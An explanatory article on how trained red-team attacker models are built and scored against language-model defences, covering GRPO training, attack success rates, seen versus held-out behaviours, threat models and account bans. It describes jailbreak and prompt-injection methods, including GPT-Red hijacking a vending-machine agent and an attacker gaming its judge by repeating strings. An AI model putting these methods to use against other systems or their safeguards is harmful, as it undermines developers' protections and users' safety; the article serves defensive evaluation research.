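# Seen and held-out behaviours in the evaluation of trained red-team attackers

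## What is a trained red-team attacker, and how is its success measured?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually a text prompt meant to get the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. People can write such prompts by hand, but this is slow and they miss things. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to write them. Some also train that second model, updating its weights according to which of its prompts worked, which makes it a trained red-team attacker. Its main use is to test defences, meaning any training or filtering that a developer adds to make attacks fail. Researchers usually summarise the results as a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

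*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes a harmless experiment that shows all the parts of a red-team evaluation. Language models were given small tasks, such as turning an English description into a computer command, and an attacker could append text to the material the model had to work on. The attacker tried to make the model start its reply with "Hacked!". The *target* is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. The *behaviour* is what the attacker wants from the target, stated in a sentence ("the reply starts with 'Hacked!'"). An *attempt* is one attack prompt together with the target's response, and the *judge* decides whether the response shows the behaviour. Here the judge is a rule that checks the first word. A rule that simple can't identify harmful behaviours such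 as help with fraud, so the judge for those is usually another language model, which makes mistakes.

### Fixed prompts, searches and trained weights

The easiest attack is a static one, which uses the same prompt or template against every defence. Developers can collect the known templates and train their models to resist them, and have largely done so. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three recent Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation almost never worked on these models, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face.

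An attacker can adapt by searching. A search program tries a prompt for one behaviour, checks the target's response, revises the prompt and tries again. Once it has a prompt for that behaviour, it starts over for the next. A trained attacker instead updates its weights from each attempt, so it retains what it has learned when it moves to another behaviour.

A defence can hold up against one attack and fail against another. Shah and colleagues tested a defence that fine-tunes the target to answer an attacked prompt as it would have answered the clean one. With this defence on the open model Qwen3-8B, static templates got the model to output "Hacked!" in 2.5% of attempts. An attacker trained against the same defended model succeeded on 94.4% of chores it had not seen in training. Part of that gap arises because the trained attacker had eight tries at each chore, while the 2.5% is an average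 over single tries.

### One training step

Most recent trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied it to writing attack prompts in *Jailbreak-R1*.

A step begins when the training program picks a behaviour and samples a group of different prompts for it from the attacker. Shah and colleagues used groups of 16 in the "Hacked!" experiment. The program sends each prompt to the target, and a judge scores the responses, in the simplest case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The program then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the attacker's weights to make above-average prompts more probable and below-average ones less probable. The target's weights do not change. Then the program picks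 the next behaviour, or in this experiment the next chore. A full run took 1,200 steps and about 19,200 attempts.

The comparison with the group goes through a number called the advantage. For attempt *i* with score *r_i* in a group with scores *r*, it is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. The group mean stands in for a prediction of how well the attacker ought to do on this behaviour. An older method, PPO, trains a separate model of comparable size to make that prediction, so GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation. With four attempts the numbers come out like this:

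| Scores of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success is reinforced strongly, and more strongly in larger groups. One success among 16, for example, has an advantage of +3.87. But the overall update is largest when the group splits evenly between successes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for pass/fail scores, the update's size is proportional to the standard deviation in the table's third column, √(s(G−s))/G for *s* successes among *G* attempts.

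In the bottom two rows, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so implementations either set the advantage to zero by convention or add a tiny constant to the denominator. Either way, the advantage is zero. As *ExTra* (2026) points out, only the penalty that many training runs include for drifting too far from the original model can still move the weights. That penalty carries no information about the target. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual training curves look normal while this happens.

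A well-defended target refuses nearly everything at first, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a group of 16 independent attempts fails entirely with probability 0.99^16, or 85%, and the attacker learns nothing from that group. *PISmith* (2026), which is about attackers of the "Hacked!" kind, treats these sparse rewards as the core difficulty of the method. A common remedy is to begin with something easier. Guo and colleagues deliberately weakened the target to make three versions of it, then trained the attacker on them from the weakest to the strongest. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) uses a sequence of different targets, on the reasoning that an attacker trained on an easier one will already succeed occasionally against the next.

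Another remedy is to use a judge that gives partial marks. If four failed attempts score 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as in the first row of the table, as if the best attempt had fully succeeded. *Learning to Inject* (2026) counts this as a merit of GRPO, since the attacker gets a usable signal even when all its scores are low. However, this also trains the attacker on any small distinctions the judge makes, whether or not they are sound.

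Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is another way to train an attacker. It takes pairs of prompts, one that the judge scored high and one that it scored low, and adjusts the attacker's weights to make the high-scoring prompt more probable relative to the low-scoring one. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) train their attacker this way over several cycles, drawing fresh pairs from the improved attacker each time.

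### Counting successes

"Attack success rate" can mean two quite different things. The per-attempt ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed. Best-of-k success is the share of behaviours on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt on a behaviour succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of breaking that behaviour within *k* attempts is

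1 − (1 − p)^k

When *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 57% with eight attempts and more than 98% with forty, even though the attacker and target are the same.

Some published comparisons have been misleading because they allowed attacks different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study had allowed its own attack 392 responses per request and the rival only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. They also put 160 requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B, an older model, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same model and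 requests with a single try.

The formula applies to a single behaviour and is misleading when used with an average over many. Suppose ten behaviours have an average per-attempt success rate of 10%. If each has a 10% chance, best-of-8 success is 57%. If one always works and the other nine never do, it stays at 10% however many attempts are made. Real targets lie somewhere between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts at a uniform 4.7% would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assigns each request its own success probability and estimates the distribution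 of those probabilities from a small number of attempts before projecting to a larger number.

Attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which the attack used one fixed string per behaviour and the target ran with its randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts were almost identical. The fix was to turn the randomness back on, and the paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses each behaviour drew.

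The independence formula is unnecessary when the attempts have been recorded. If *s* of the *M* stored attempts on a behaviour succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains a success is 1 − C(M−s, k)/C(M, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, two successes in eight stored attempts give 79% for a budget of four attempts. Limbach and colleagues use this formula to report results for smaller budgets than the one they ran.

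The judge's errors affect all of these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's responses correctly. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two targets, the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%, which makes one target look safer than the other.

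### Reusing an attacker on new requests

The idea of training an attacker once and then using it on requests it has not seen goes back at least to *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024). The strongest attacks at the time used search and took from 20 minutes to several hours to produce a single prompt. AdvPrompter was a language model that read a request and wrote a suffix for it in one or two seconds. Its training alternated between a fast search for suffixes that worked and fine-tuning on the suffixes it found. Paulus and colleagues describe this approach as amortised optimisation, meaning that the attacker does the computation for many search problems during training and can then solve new problems of the same kind quickly. They also tried reinforcement learning but left it out of their main results because it performed poorly.

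Training the attacker took about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target with seven billion parameters. Finding a prompt by search takes 20 minutes, so the same time would produce about fifty prompts, ignoring differences in hardware. Anyone who wants many more than fifty is better off with the trained attacker, provided it works on requests that were not in its training set.

Checking that proviso requires separating *seen* behaviours, which the attacker practised on during training, from *held-out* behaviours, which nobody used to train or tune it. Tuning counts because a researcher who picks the training settings that work best on some behaviours has fitted the attacker to them, even if the attacker never trained on them. Paulus and colleagues divided 520 harmful instructions into 60% for training, 20% for validation (tuning) and 20% for the final test. Limbach and colleagues trained on 60 behaviours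 and kept 40 out of both training and tuning.

AdvPrompter jailbroke Vicuna-7b, a weakly protected model, on 33.4% of held-out instructions with one attempt and 87.5% with ten. (If every attempt had independently had a 33.4% chance of success, ten attempts would have given 98%.) Under a stricter judge that awards partial credit, the ten-attempt score was 72.8%. Llama 2 7B was much harder to jailbreak, with success rates of 1.0% for one attempt and 7.7% for ten. The trained attacker could therefore be reused on new instructions, but its success depended heavily on the target model.

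Later attackers are also reusable but are trained differently. Guo and colleagues trained theirs with GRPO on about 5,000 requests and reran AdvPrompter as a baseline. AdvPrompter's success rate was 57.5% on a Vicuna model, but 8.0% on GPT-4o and 5.5% on Claude 3.5, where their own attacker reached 62.0% and 36.0%. Limbach and colleagues trained an attacker with DPO and tested it on a version of Llama 3 8B defended with Circuit Breakers. It elicited 72% of held-out behaviours within 512 attempts per behaviour, while the best of the seven other attacks they ran elicited 25%.

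Training does not have to lead to reuse, though. *Learning to Inject* restarts the optimisation for each attack problem and continues until the attacker gets a perfect score or runs out of queries. This changes the attacker's weights, as any training does, but it is in effect a resource-intensive search for one answer. To interpret a trained attacker's score, readers therefore need to know whether it was trained on the behaviours being scored. In a second experiment, with harmful requests, Shah and colleagues trained on 15 behaviours, held out 85, and gave the attacker 40 attempts at each. They report the two groups separately, so readers can distinguish the results for someone who can train on the desired behaviour against the target from those for someone who uses an already trained attacker on a new behaviour.

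## Which adversary does each number describe?

Security researchers describe an adversary with a *threat model*, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. A trained attacker's scores on seen and held-out behaviours fit different threat models, even when the target is the same.

The *fixed-goal adversary* knows in advance which behaviour it wants and can practise eliciting it from the target. The *reusing adversary* applies an already trained attacker to new behaviours, making few further attempts at each.

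| | Fixed-goal adversary | Reusing adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One behaviour or a short list, chosen before training | Whatever behaviour comes up next |
| Knows | The exact behaviour, and how to recognise a success while practising | The general kind of behaviour during training, and the exact one only when the attack begins |
| Can query | The target, hundreds or thousands of times on the wanted behaviour | The target on other behaviours during training, then a few dozen times on the new one |
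| Can spend | A whole training run on this goal | A share of a training run that serves many behaviours |

The fixed-goal adversary and the reusing adversary may know the defence equally well, and can train against the defended target for equally long. The only difference is that the reusing adversary has not practised on the behaviour it eventually tries to elicit. A score on seen behaviours therefore describes the fixed-goal adversary, and a score on held-out behaviours describes the reusing one.

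Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, some of them with a trained attacker of the fixed-goal kind. This attacker trained on the same samples used for the reported results. Each pass over a sample consisted of 32 separate sessions of five successive attempts, or 160 attempts in total, and the attacker received the target's response and a score after each attempt. GRPO updated the attacker's weights across sessions, and the attacker also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. It reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, the defence on which Limbach and colleagues' attacker broke 72% of held-out behaviours. The two evaluations used different behaviours and judges, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of training on the reported samples.

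In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) built a reusable attacker that takes a goal in ordinary language and writes attacks for it, even if the goal was left out of training. They also assumed that nobody had a good judge for the left-out goals at training time. Their reason is that models now write code and operate software, which keeps creating new kinds of misuse that existing content-safety classifiers rarely cover. A developer who learns of a new kind of misuse wants to test for it without first training another attacker.

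OpenAI's GPT-Red has a similar purpose. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a "drop-in" red teamer for any target and scenario. They trained it mainly for prompt injection, where an adversary hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Under their unusually explicit threat model, the attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, usually sees the user's latest message, and can query the target a limited number of times before submitting its final attack.

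### Counting the attempts

The jailbreak experiment by Shah and colleagues makes the difference between the two adversaries countable. The attacker went through 15 training behaviours three times. On each visit it ran eight parallel sessions, each with up to five rounds and one attempt per round. If every session ran to its full length, training took

15 behaviours × 3 passes × 8 sessions × 5 rounds = 1,800 attempts

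or 120 per behaviour. The weights changed once per visit, so the whole run had only 45 updates. In the evaluation the weights stayed fixed, and every behaviour got another 8 × 5 = 40 attempts.

| | Attempts in training | Attempts in evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seen behaviour | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| A held-out behaviour | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Both scores are best-of-40, so seen and held-out behaviours have the same budget at evaluation. But the target has also faced 120 training attempts at each seen behaviour, which brings the total to 160, compared with 40 for a held-out one. Most of the training serves both kinds of behaviour, though. For any one seen behaviour, 1,680 of the 1,800 training attempts were at the other 14, and anything general the attacker learned from those is equally available for a held-out behaviour.

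The attacker also gets feedback during its 40 attempts on a held-out behaviour. From the second round of a session, it receives its own earlier attempts on that behaviour, the beginning of each response, and the judge's score for each. The eight opening attempts, one per session, are made without this information, while the other 32 can build on a failure. The held-out score therefore describes an adversary who adapts within a session but no longer retrains. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker wrote its attacks on held-out goals without feedback from the target, so a held-out score from their set-up would describe a different reusing adversary from the one in Shah and colleagues'.

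Shah and colleagues call the seen case "the stronger threat model". In security, a stronger threat model gives the adversary more resources, in this case 120 practice attempts on the behaviour itself. The phrase refers to those resources and doesn't by itself imply a higher score. They also say that the seen scores should be treated as upper bounds, which needs a separate argument.

How much stronger the seen case is depends on the experiment. They use the same phrase for their "Hacked!" attacker, which made about 19,200 training attempts on 100 chores, or 192 per chore, followed by eight at evaluation. A seen chore got 200 attempts and a held-out chore got eight, a ratio of 25 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. (The chore was new there, while the wanted behaviour stayed the same.)

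### What reuse costs

The 1,800 training attempts are a one-time cost. If the adversary goes on to attack *n* new behaviours with 40 attempts each, the average cost per behaviour is

40 + 1,800/n

| New behaviours attacked | Share of training attempts | Average attempts per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,840 |
| 15 | 120 | 160 |
| 85 | 21 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 42 |

Training an attacker for reuse makes no sense for a single new behaviour, because anyone willing to make 1,800 training attempts would do better to consider directing them at the behaviour they want. With 15 new behaviours, the average including training is 160 attempts per behaviour, the same as for a seen behaviour in the experiment, and with more than 15 the average is lower. Shah and colleagues held out 85 behaviours, and evaluating the attacker on them took 3,400 attempts, nearly twice as many as training it.

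These figures are attempts per behaviour attacked, whether or not the attack works. Dividing by the success rate gives the attempts per behaviour broken. If the attacker broke half of 85 new behaviours, each success would have taken about 122 attempts.

The person who trains an attacker also need not be the person who uses it. Limbach and colleagues have put their trained attackers online. Someone who downloads one only has to run the attempts on the new behaviour, so the bottom row of the table is close to their situation even if they attack just one behaviour.

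### Is it legitimate to practise on the test?

Scoring a machine learning system on its own training examples is a well-known error. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences, tries to prevent this error in red teaming. It has 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and researchers are not supposed to use the test behaviours to develop attacks or defences. It also supplies separate judges for development and testing, because several earlier attacks had optimised against the same judge that later graded them.

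The best argument for this rule is that practice can teach an attacker things that are true only of the test, such as a phrasing that works for one request and no other, or an error that the judge makes on one topic. Nasr and colleagues ran into the judge problem when they attacked a defence called StruQ. Their attacker learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, which revealed nothing about the defence. They recommend watching what the attacker does, and they checked their reported attacks by hand. Without such checks, a high score on seen behaviours could mostly reflect the list of behaviours and the judge.

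Security researchers have a different worry, that weak attacks make bad defences look good. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. All thirteen had appeared at leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in research on language models. They argue that defences should be scored against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computation. They consider a defence broken even if defeating it takes a cluster of GPUs 24 hours.

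Attacks on image classifiers also suggest the best reply to the charge of contamination. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker optimises changes to that same picture, and researchers routinely do this with test images. This is legitimate because the classifier is the system under test and the attack is the measuring instrument. Contamination in the usual sense would mean that the classifier had trained on the test images. By the same reasoning, an attacker that practises on the scored behaviours can't make the target look safer than it is. As long as the judge is right about what counts as a success, the practice can only reveal more ways to break the target.

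HarmBench allows more optimisation on test behaviours in practice than its rule suggests. Several of the attacks it compares are searches, which optimise a separate prompt for each test behaviour. The paper's stated objection is to researchers adjusting a method *by hand* for each behaviour, since the method is then no longer automated. That objection doesn't apply to a trained attacker that restarts its training for every behaviour, which is in effect a search.

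I think the dispute is mostly about which claim the score supports, and the two sides are compatible on that question. The claim that a defence stops someone who wants a particular behaviour is about the target, and testing it properly requires an attacker that has practised on that behaviour. If the claim is instead that the attacker works on unfamiliar requests, the scored behaviours must be kept out of its training. The security norm also concerns the defence more than the behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues ask for an attack tuned to the particular defence, and Shah and colleagues met that requirement on held-out behaviours too, by training a new attacker against each defended target. The complaint of contamination is right when someone presents a score on seen behaviours as evidence of general skill, or ranks it against the score of an attack that had no practice.

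### A single harmful goal

An adversary who wants one particular behaviour from one particular model has no reason to leave that behaviour out of training, so the held-out score does not describe them. The seen score is closer but not exact, because Shah and colleagues' attacker divided its 1,800 attempts among 15 behaviours, whereas this adversary could use all 1,800 on one.

An adversary needs some way to recognise success during practice. With prompt injection this is often easy, because the adversary can check whether the file was deleted or the data arrived. It is harder for someone seeking dangerous technical knowledge. A novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and an attacker trained on a judge with the same weakness would learn to elicit plausible wrong answers.

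One experiment with GPT-Red combined fixed goals with a reusable attacker. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. GPT-Red had been trained for other scenarios, as a reused attacker would be, but it could rehearse these exact goals before it attacked the real machine. Neither a standard seen score nor a held-out score with 40 attempts on the live target quite describes an adversary with both advantages.

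Some goals that look like a single behaviour also consist of many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its protections keep the risk of misuse low. It considers a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm. Although the project is fixed from the start, such a person would put many requests to the model and discover most of them along the way, which makes them a reusing adversary for most of those requests. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. In those cases an adversary can also most easily list the wanted behaviours in advance and train on them, so the seen score deserves the most weight.

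### A service that sells jailbreaks

A seller who accepts any request can't train on it before the customer sends it, so the customer cares about the held-out score. Quoting the seen score would be false advertising. The machine learning rule of reporting held-out scores is right here for a purely practical reason.

Such a seller would ideally offer what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, an automatic procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unprotected model would have given. A trained attacker with a very high held-out score would come close, although it may need dozens of attempts per question. The buyer pays the seller's price and doesn't have to make the 1,800 training attempts. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore watches black markets and buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what a novice might conceivably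 spend.

But the seller can keep training. Every order provides a new behaviour and scored attempts on it, so behaviours that many customers request soon become seen behaviours. After a year, the service would probably be a fixed-goal adversary for popular requests and a reusing adversary for unusual ones. A held-out score from the day it opened would no longer apply to the popular requests.

### A provider that bans accounts

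The discussion so far has treated computation as the only limit on attempts. On a commercial service, failed attacks also attract attention. Limbach and colleagues planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red teaming. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give a simple formula for this. They wrote about attacks on image filters, but the reasoning carries over:

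cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c_0 is the small cost of each one. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the system flags as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query, which is much larger because a flag may lead to a suspension or a ban. An adversary can buy more accounts, but that takes money and time.

As an invented example, suppose that a provider flags 90% of attempts and closes an account after ten flags, and that getting each new account past an identity check takes two hours. The 1,800 training attempts would produce 1,620 flags and use up 162 accounts, which would take 324 hours to set up, or about eight working weeks. The 40 attempts on one held-out behaviour would produce 36 flags and need four accounts, which would take eight hours.

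Clymer and colleagues use this kind of conversion in their evaluation design. Constant bans would slow the red team and make its results erratic, so the developer leaves the accounts open and tells red-teamers when they would have lost one. Each of these simulated bans adds time to their score. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how much time to add.

Besides taking time, flagged attempts can expose the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender, who can then limit the rate of requests, block the sender or have a person investigate. The example has 1,620 flags, far more than that. Flagged attempts also show the provider what the attacker is learning. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found,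 so an attacker that practises where the provider can see it may be training against a target that has already changed.

Bans therefore hinder the fixed-goal adversary more, because most flags come from practice. If a provider closes accounts after a few refusals, a seen score with 120 practice attempts per behaviour describes an adversary who could hardly exist on that service, unless they can practise elsewhere. This is often possible. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, and Limbach and colleagues also attacked a commercial model with an attacker trained on an open one, although an attacker trained this way may not succeed on a new target. If the target is an open model, the adversary can run it privately, with no account to ban. All of Shah and colleagues' targets were open models, so 1,800 attempts is a realistic budget against them.

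This is compatible with the case for strong attackers, and Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both the paper on flagged queries and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Unlimited computation is a sensible assumption when testing whether a defence works at all, but it doesn't imply unlimited queries to a service that monitors them. A test without that monitoring doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against the monitored service. Wallace and colleagues write that one of their own evaluations inflated success rates compared with those of real attackers because it omitted the protections around the model.

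Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can weight them to suit their own case. For a trained attacker, this means reporting both counts separately for training and evaluation. A provider with strict bans could then judge whether an attacker could feasibly do the training behind a seen score on its service, and the developer of an open model could ignore the flagged counts.

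## In what sense is the seen-behaviour score an upper bound?

Shah and colleagues write that their attacker's scores on seen behaviours "should be treated as upper bounds for the adaptive attacker". This could mean that the same attacker can't exceed these scores on behaviours it hasn't practised, or that nobody who adapts an attack to the target can exceed them. The second limit matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The seen score is usually an upper bound on the same attacker's success on new behaviours, but it is a lower bound on the success of the best attack anyone could mount.

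### Three success rates

It helps to give the quantities letters:

- H is the trained attacker's success rate on held-out behaviours.
- S is the same attacker's success rate on seen behaviours.
- V, for vulnerability, is the success rate of the best possible attack with the same number of attempts per behaviour at evaluation.

In Shah and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, V would be the success rate of someone who always makes the best possible 40 attempts. That person might use a trained model, a search program or their own ingenuity, and V does not account for preparation time. Researchers can measure H and S but not V, because nobody can try every prompt.

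Written out for *k* attempts, V is

V = average over behaviours *b* of [ maximum over attacks *a* of P(*a* breaks *b* within *k* attempts) ]

V takes the maximum over attacks for each behaviour before averaging, so the attack can differ between behaviours. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a model's local vulnerability in the same order, taking the most damaging rewording of each input and then averaging. All three letters stand for long-run rates, and a measured score can be above or below the true rate by chance, especially when it comes from only 15 behaviours.

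### Why S should be at least H

Suppose that training improves the attacker on all behaviours by some general amount, and on the practised ones by a further amount that doesn't carry over. The general part cancels when H is subtracted from S:

S − H = (how much easier the seen behaviours were to begin with) + (extra gain from practising them)

S is at least H if this sum isn't negative. That depends on four premises: the two sets are equally difficult, they get the same budget at evaluation, the training worked, and the judge treats both sets alike.

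*Equal difficulty* matters because the choice of behaviours can affect the scores more than practice does. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a separate attacker for each behaviour against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. All the behaviours were requests for instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs. The attackers' average success rate per attempt was 67% on one set of four behaviours and 4% on another set of four, with the same target and training method. If an experimenter had used the harder four for practice and held out the easier four, the benefit of practice could not plausibly have made up the difference. Assigning behaviours at random to the seen and held-out sets removes this problem on average, although any single split can still be uneven.

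*Equal budgets* matter because H could easily exceed S if the attacker had one attempt at each seen behaviour and 40 at each held-out one. Shah and colleagues allow the same number of attempts for both, but their attacker also has a memory outside its weights. During training, the program stores up to 20 successful prompts per behaviour and can show the attacker one of them when it retries that behaviour. If that store carries over into evaluation, the attacker may start with a working prompt for a seen behaviour but with none for a held-out one, which would raise S without any further learning.

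*Training that worked* means that practice made the attacker better at the behaviours it practised, which often doesn't happen. Burzyński and colleagues also tried a method that rewards the attacker according to responses from a copy of the target with weakened refusals. In 40 of 48 runs on a single behaviour, the attacker, which was also safety-trained, kept refusing to write attack prompts and scored zero. Training can also succeed in a way that lowers a best-of-*k* score. When the same researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, two of three runs ended with an attacker that wrote almost the same prompt every time. Forty near-identical attempts are only slightly more likely to produce a success than one. If prompts become more repetitive on practised behaviours than on held-out ones, practice could raise the per-attempt success rate on the practised behaviours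 and still lower their best-of-40 score.

*A judge that treats both sets alike* is needed because Shah and colleagues use the same judge to reward the attacker in training and to score it afterwards. If the attacker learns to exploit the judge's errors on a seen topic, S will rise above H, as expected, but for a reason unrelated to the target. A judge that is stricter about the seen topics could instead push S below H.

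If the split were random and training always returned the attacker with the highest success on the seen behaviours, out of all the attackers it could produce, the inequality would provably hold on average. Let *m* be the highest average success that any of these attackers achieves over the whole pool of seen and held-out behaviours.

1. On the seen behaviours, the returned attacker does at least as well as the attacker that is best over the whole pool. Over many random splits, that pool-wide best attacker averages *m* on the seen part, so S averages at least *m*.
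2. No attacker exceeds *m* over the whole pool. An attacker that averages at least *m* on the seen part must therefore average at most *m* on the rest, so H averages at most *m*.

Real training is far from this ideal. Each update to Shah and colleagues' attacker used a single behaviour, and could undo part of what the attacker had learned from another. Experiments also usually use one split, while the theorem concerns the average over many. It is therefore reasonable to expect S ≥ H, but particular experiments can violate it, as some of Shah and colleagues' measurements do.

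### Why S can't exceed V

The relation between S and V needs much weaker assumptions. V uses the best attack for each behaviour, chosen from a set that includes the trained attacker. The trained attacker's success on the seen behaviours therefore can't be higher than V on those behaviours, whether or not the training worked. For the same reason, H can't exceed V on the held-out behaviours.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about image classifiers. It defines the true risk as the average loss when an adversary replaces each image with the nearby image that causes the highest loss. Any actual attack gives a lower bound on this risk. The paper calls the shortfall the model's *obscurity* to that attack, because it reflects weaknesses that the attack fails to find. In the notation used here, V −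 S is the target's obscurity to the trained attacker.

Obscurity can be large. Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published defences with a stronger attack. One defence, which cleans up images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy under the earlier attack to zero. Another, which trains the classifier on attacked images, started at 47% and barely changed. A reader could not have known from the original scores that only the second was roughly right.

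Because an attack score is biased downwards, using more behaviours makes S more precise without bringing it closer to V. By contrast, a classifier's error rate on a random test set is as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low, and a bigger test set brings it closer to the true rate.

All of this assumes that the judge counts only real successes. The measured score can exceed V if the judge accepts wrong or harmless answers. Burzyński and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to judge its own responses, then checked for this problem by having five other models re-score some of them. All five were stricter, so the researchers describe their success rates on this target as an upper estimate. This is a third meaning of "upper", which concerns the judge's leniency rather than practice.

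### A worked example

Suppose 100 behaviours are split at random into 20 seen and 80 held-out ones, and the judge makes no mistakes. The attacker gets 40 attempts at each behaviour. The behaviours fall into four kinds, in the same proportions in both sets.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of pool | Broken when held out | Broken when seen | Broken by the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the attacker's general approach | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
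| Gives way only to wording that the attacker finds through practice | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way only to an approach this attacker never tries | 25% | No | No | Yes |
| Resists every attack within 40 attempts | 25% | No | No | No |
| Total | 100% | H = 30% | S = 50% | V = 75% |

The attacker breaks 10 of the 20 seen behaviours (50%) and 24 of the 80 held-out ones (30%). A reader can treat 50% as a generous upper bound on its success rate for unfamiliar requests, but can't conclude that half of these behaviours are safe, because a different attack would break half of the ones that survived.

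Now suppose the developer studies the successful prompts and trains the target to resist both the general approach and the wordings found through practice. Re-running the same evaluation gives H = 0% and S = 0%. The training did make the target safer, since V fell from 75% to 25%, but a quarter of the behaviours can still be elicited and the evaluation detects none of them. Training a fresh attacker against the new target would help only if that attacker discovered the approach the first one missed.

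### What a score of zero can hide

Burzyński and colleagues' main experiment is a real example of this. They compared two ways of training an attacker on a single behaviour. One was direct reinforcement learning, with ordinary GRPO against the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. The other, which they call Curriculum of Models, trained the attacker in stages. They fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b so that it rarely refused, then applied this change at decreasing strength to produce six targets, from the compliant copy to the original model. The attacker moved to the next target once its average score on the current one reached 60 out of 100.

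Both attackers made about 25,600 practice attempts at their one behaviour, over 200 times as many as Shah and colleagues' attacker made at each of its own. The researchers then tested both against the original target, counting only responses that met every criterion in a strict rubric. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Behaviour | Direct, one attempt | Staged, one attempt | Direct, 32 attempts | Staged, 32 attempts |
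|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explosive | 0% | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Second explosive | 0% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| First illegal drug | 16% | 59% | 85% | 100% |
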